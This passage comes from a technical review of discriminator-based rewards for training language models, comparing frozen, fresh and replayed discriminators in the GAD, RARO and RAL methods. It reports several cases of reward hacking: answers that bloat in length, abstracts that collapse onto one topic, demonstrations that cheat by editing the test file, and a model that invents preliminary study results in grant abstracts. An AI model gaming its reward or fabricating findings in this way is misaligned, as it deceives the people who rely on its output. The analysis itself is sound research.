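In the capital-of-Australia example, one exact update with a KL penalty of weight 1 moves the original model's probabilities to match the demonstrators'. The probability of A (correct, demonstrators' style) rises from 0.20 to 0.80, that of B (correct, model's style) falls from 0.50 to 0.15, and that of C (wrong) falls from 0.30 to 0.05.

The policy now has nothing left to learn from the demonstrators, but the old reward still scores A far above B. If training applies that reward again and measures the KL penalty from the new model, the probabilities become about 0.98, 0.01 and 0.003, the same as after a single update with half the penalty weight. A third update would raise A's probability to 0.999.

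The reward was exact, and it still destroyed the policy's variety. B is just as correct as A and has almost disappeared.

If the penalty had stayed anchored to the original model at its full weight, the policy would have stopped at the demonstrators' proportions.

### Frozen: outputs that were never negatives

A frozen reward can also misjudge answers unlike those it was trained on, which is a worse problem than overshooting. Suppose the policy tries a new answer, D, which names Canberra and then adds a thousand words about the city's history. Neither the demonstrators nor the original model wrote D, so its density ratio is 0/0. No training pair constrains its score, and the network extrapolates from the answers it was trained on. If the demonstrators' answers were usually a little longer than the model's, D may get a very high score.

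The policy then writes D more and more often, but a frozen discriminator's score for D stays the same. In the GAD experiments, Ye and colleagues found that answers grew to 1,300 tokens in this way, and agents in Atari games exploited similar loopholes in frozen reward models. If the discriminator kept learning, D would soon appear among its negatives and never among the demonstrations, so the discriminator would lower D's score until the policy stopped producing it.

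Bou and colleagues tried a frozen judge that had never trained on the policy's samples. The policy, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrote research abstracts from a single prompt that gave no topic. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, saw each abstract next to a real one and picked the one it judged to be real. Haiku's instructions described the real abstracts as medical and biomedical. The policy got a reward of 1 when Haiku picked its abstract and 0 otherwise.

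The reward rose steadily, but by the end of training 125 of 128 abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on the Pacific oyster. Two abstracts that the paper prints in full both describe 28 days of exposure and oysters with a mean shell length of 57.2 millimeters. The team's test for biomedical topics excluded environmental toxicology, so this theme didn't qualify.

Haiku judged each abstract separately, so it couldn't penalize an abstract about oysters for following a hundred others on the same topic. A judge that keeps training can, because it learns that abstracts about oysters nearly always come from the policy. When Bou and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge that kept training, almost all the abstracts became biomedical. Their variety dropped at first and then returned to about its original level.

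This comparison changes more than the schedule, because Haiku never trained on the 5,000 reference abstracts and gave a yes-or-no verdict, while the Qwen judge gave a probability. The GAD experiment is a cleaner test of freezing because its frozen discriminator had trained on the student's own answers.

### Fresh: a target that moves

Training the discriminator only on the policy's latest samples closes such loopholes, but the ideal reward then changes with every policy update. Suppose the policy in the running example now produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. The ideal rewards are then 0.13, −0.66 and 1.61. C, the wrong answer, has the highest reward because the demonstrators write it five times as often as the policy does.

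This is correct for imitation, and an exact update with a penalty weight of 1 would raise C to 5% and stop there. With a weak penalty, the policy can overshoot 5% before the discriminator adjusts. Once the discriminator adjusts, C's reward turns negative and the policy produces C less often.

Three papers from 2018 describe this problem in image GANs. *On Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks* treats each version of the generator as a new task for the discriminator, which no longer sees samples from earlier versions. Neural networks tend to forget old tasks while learning new ones. According to *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, the generator can therefore return to images that the discriminator once recognized as fake, which leads to oscillation. A perfect generator wouldn't solve this, because, as *Self-Supervised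 GAN to Counter Forgetting* points out, the discriminator could then do no better than chance, so it would not need to retain anything it had learned.

### Replayed: old samples stay in the pool

The usual remedy is to keep some old samples among the negatives. If half of the negatives in the last example come from the original model, the mixture contains A, B and C in proportions of 0.45, 0.395 and 0.155. The ideal rewards become 0.58, −0.97 and −1.13, so the wrong answer again has the lowest reward even though the current policy rarely writes it. Old samples also tend to be worse than new ones, so replay lowers the share of good answers among the negatives.

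Replaying old negatives biases the rewards. Suppose the policy already matches the demonstrators' proportions exactly. With fresh negatives, every reward would be zero. If half of the negatives come from the original model, the rewards are 0.47, −0.77 and −1.25, because the discriminator still penalizes responses that the policy no longer overproduces. An exact update then moves the policy past the demonstrators' proportions, to about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01.

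The bias fades if the pool drops its oldest samples, because once the policy stops changing, the pool eventually fills with samples like its current ones. Dropping samples sooner therefore reduces the bias but also gives less protection against old failures. The methods in this table handle this trade-off differently.

| Method | Share of negatives from the replay pool | How far back the pool goes |
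|---|---|---|
| Persistent-negative distillation | one-half | about 16 steps |
| RARO | one-half | all of training |
| VARL | one-half | all of training, correct answers only |
| RAL, for grant abstracts | one-third | 500 steps |

Cai and colleagues added replay to RARO after they saw the policy cycling through a fixed set of tricks. Removing replay cut the smallest model's DeepMath accuracy from 41.3% to 35.4%, a larger drop than removing any other component caused.

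### Persistent-negative distillation

Ma and colleagues tested replay by changing only the discriminator's training data in GAD. They stored up to 4,096 comparisons, each with its prompt, the teacher's answer and a past student answer, and drew half of every discriminator batch from this pool. Each old comparison replaced a new one, so the discriminator trained as much as in ordinary GAD. The student still learned only from fresh answers.

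The teacher was again GPT-5 Chat. Three language models graded the students' answers to four sets of prompts against reference answers, where a score of 50 means equal quality. The table shows averages over the four sets.

| Student and judge | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | GAD, fresh negatives | GAD, half replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-72B judge | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
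| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-27B judge | 41.5 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B judge | 42.4 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-72B judge | 46.0 | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-27B judge | 37.5 | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B judge | 39.8 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

Replay added 1.0 to 2.0 points on average and helped in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set, though these results aren't independent because they share prompts and answers. The improvement is large compared with GAD's own gain over supervised fine-tuning. For the Qwen student, replay's gain was larger than GAD's according to two of the three judges.

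Replay also made the discriminator steadier. Ma and colleagues measured its accuracy, meaning how often it ranked the teacher's answer above a fresh student answer. When accuracy is below 50%, it ranks the student's answer higher more often than not, so the student has probably found something that earns an undeserved reward. In one run of 748 updates, this happened six times with fresh negatives and once with replay. The lowest accuracy was 41% with fresh negatives and 46% with replay. These dips were rare even with fresh negatives, and one run can't show that they caused the difference in quality.

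Ma and colleagues attribute the benefit of replay partly to forgotten failures, such as a type of hallucination that disappears from the latest samples and later returns. But a pool that goes back 16 steps covers only about 2% of that run, so replay seems more likely to have helped by smoothing the reward from one step to the next.

Their theory supports this reading. They prove that replay brings the learned reward closer to the ideal fresh reward if it reduces random error by more than the squared bias it adds. The experiments measure neither quantity, so they don't show whether replay met this condition. The experiments do show that replay changed the reward itself. When the final discriminators from the two methods scored the same answers, their rankings had an average correlation of 0.80.

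### Reinforced adversarial learning

Bou and colleagues call their method *reinforced adversarial learning* (RAL). A separate language model, the judge, reads the prompt and the final answer, but not the reasoning. It outputs a single token, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one, and the probability of A is the policy's only reward. Answers in the wrong format get a reward of zero and never reach the judge, so it can't use format errors to identify generated answers. The policy trains with GRPO and a KL penalty.

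An *update gate* keeps the judge from getting too far ahead of the policy. The judge skips its update when a running average of its accuracy passes a threshold (75% in most experiments). A limit on consecutive skips, usually 50, ensures that the judge eventually trains on the current policy's answers. RAL therefore alternates between fresh negatives and short periods with a frozen reward.

The team tested RAL on three tasks with checkable answers, using the checker only to measure results. In the first, the policy multiplied two four-digit numbers. In Countdown-Code, which Damani and colleagues had also used, it had to combine given numbers into a target value by editing a program. In the third, it worked out a molecule's chemical formula from SMILES, a one-line text notation for molecular structure.

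| Task and policy size | Supervised fine-tuning | Training with a verifier | RAL, judge as large as the policy | RAL, larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, 0.6 billion | 0.5% | 93.8% | 86.1% | 94.9% (4 billion) |
| Countdown-Code, 1.7 billion | 44.9% | 85.8% | 71.8% | 87.8% (32 billion) |
| SMILES to formula, 8 billion | 94.5% | 67.9% | 77.3% | 81.6% (32 billion) |

On the first two tasks, RAL with a larger judge matched training with a verifier, and the small differences in RAL's favor are within the margins of error. RAL took longer to reach that performance, and on Countdown-Code the judge had almost 19 times as many parameters as the policy.

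The density ratio explains why assuming that the policy's answers are worse does no harm in multiplication, where the references are always right and each problem has only one right answer. If a fraction a of the policy's samples are correct, an ideal judge gives the correct product a probability of 1/(1 + a) and every wrong product a probability of 0. The reward for a correct answer falls from 0.83 when the policy is right 20% of the time to 0.52 when it is right 94% of the time. It always stays above the reward for a wrong answer, and GRPO removes the shrinkage by dividing by the standard deviation.

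An ideal judge is then as good as a verifier. An actual judge has to recognize the right product in a single token, without working it out first, which is probably why larger judges do better. In Countdown-Code, the judge matches a verifier less closely because a puzzle can have several solutions, and a correct expression that the reference model would seldom choose still counts as a negative. The judge's accuracy on this task stayed above chance throughout training.

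The judges also had help beyond the example answers themselves. The Countdown-Code judge's prompt listed the rules for a valid solution and indicated whether the policy had changed the test file. The references came from GPT-5.5, and a program had removed every incorrect one.

RAL clearly beat the verifier only in chemistry. Bou and colleagues suggest that this is because the judge can give partial credit. If all eight of the policy's formulas are wrong, a verifier gives eight zeros, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing. A judge can still score a formula that is off by one hydrogen atom above one that is badly wrong. They observed useful differences in reward within many more groups of answers under RAL.

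But this may not be the full explanation. In another run, the team multiplied the judge's score by the verifier's result, so wrong answers again got zero, with no partial credit. A molecule also has only one correct formula, though it can be written in different ways, so after GRPO's rescaling this reward should be almost the same as the verifier's alone. The run still reached 77.6%, nearly ten points more than with the verifier alone. The reported margins of error match the uncertainty from using 800 test questions, so they leave out chance differences between training runs, which may account for some of RAL's lead.

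Supervised fine-tuning scored 94.5% on this task, far higher than either. Turning the references into a reward is wasted effort when a model can learn the answers from them directly.

### Does a larger judge or longer training make the difference?

RAL's success seems to conflict with the results of Damani and colleagues, whose discriminator used alone didn't make bug fixes more accurate or meaningfully improve results on Countdown-Code. Their discriminator was the same size as the policy, and they trained for one pass over the data, about 170 steps for bug fixing and 120 for Countdown-Code. RAL's best Countdown-Code run needed about 4,000 steps to pass the verifier, and by then its policy had written about 17 times as many answers as theirs.

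Training length is a better candidate than judge size or stabilizing tricks for why RAL improved at all. Judge size can't be the whole reason for the gap, since RAL reached 71.8% with a judge no larger than the policy. Stabilizing tricks don't explain it either, because Damani and colleagues already used replay and a similar update gate, while RAL's Countdown-Code runs had no replay. Judge size does seem to determine how long the improvement lasts, because policies trained with smaller judges leveled off or got worse while those trained with larger judges kept improving.

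The two setups differed in too many other ways for the comparison to settle the matter. RAL's policy came from a newer model family that already reasons before answering. A tenth of Damani and colleagues' demonstrations were cheats that changed the test file, and their discriminator had to process whole files, while RAL's judge was given one expression and a list of rules.

Other experiments also show that a bigger judge isn't always better. GAD's students did slightly worse with a larger discriminator. RARO nearly matched a verifier on its own version of Countdown with a critic the same size as the policy, but that critic could reason before giving a verdict, which may partly substitute for using a larger critic.

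Bug fixing is a harder case than any of RAL's checkable tasks. A faulty program has many correct fixes, and to recognize one the judge has to work out whether the program would pass its tests. The judge can identify a fix's source much more easily from the size of the edit. A larger judge and a few thousand more steps might stop it from relying on that cue, but Bou and colleagues didn't try bug fixing. The obvious experiment is to rerun Damani and colleagues' discriminator-only training with a larger judge and more steps, first separately and then together.

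### Grant abstracts with invented findings

In their last experiment, Bou and colleagues trained a model to write abstracts for grant proposals to the U.S. National Institutes of Health from the title alone. The policy had 32 billion parameters and the judge had 235 billion. The references were about 20,000 abstracts of grants from the 2026 fiscal year, recent enough that the models were unlikely to have seen many of them.

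This was the only experiment in which RAL used replay. It also used an *averaged judge*. One copy of the judge trains as usual, while a second copy scores the policy's abstracts and moves only 0.5% of the way toward the first at each step. The reward therefore takes about 140 steps to reflect half of a change in the training copy. This keeps the reward from jumping, but also means it is always somewhat out of date.

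Evaluators saw a title with one real abstract and one generated abstract, and had to pick the generated one. The table shows how often they picked the real one by mistake, so guessing would give 50%. The human evaluators all had or were working toward a doctorate in a biomedical field.

| Writer of the abstract | Five language models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | 35% | 55% |
| The same model before RAL | at most 4% | 44% |
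| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 21% |

The experts could not tell RAL's abstracts from real ones. But their error rate has a margin of about nine points, and they were already wrong 44% of the time before the model was trained, so the improvement is much clearer with language models as evaluators. Those evaluators still spotted the generated abstract about two times in three. The test measures resemblance to real abstracts, not scientific merit. An untrained 32-billion-parameter model outscored three much stronger ones, probably more because their style is recognizable than because their science is worse.

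During training, the judge's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered, while its accuracy on replayed ones stayed high. This is consistent with replay preventing forgetting, but there was no run without replay for comparison.

The later abstracts have more coherent arguments, partly because they cite preliminary findings. For a proposal on treating kidney injury, the trained model wrote that preliminary studies in mice had shown its nanomedicine to work better than the most advanced drug candidate. The model had seen only the title and made up the studies. The real abstract reports early results for a different treatment, nanoparticles made from tellurium and caffeic acid.

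The reward directly encourages the policy to invent preliminary results. Suppose 60% of real abstracts cite such results and 20% of the policy's do. An ideal judge using only this feature would give 0.75 to an abstract that cites results and 0.33 to one that doesn't. The policy has no results to cite, so it can get the higher reward only by making them up. Applicants mention their findings because they have them, but a judge that sees only the title and abstract learns just that good abstracts contain such sentences.

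Bou and colleagues list these purported findings among the signs of better scientific argument. They also propose giving the policy real results to write about and showing the judge the same results. That could change the incentive, because real abstracts would agree with the results, and the judge could identify the policy's work by invented claims that didn't. When the judge sees only a title, it can't tell an invented finding from a real one.
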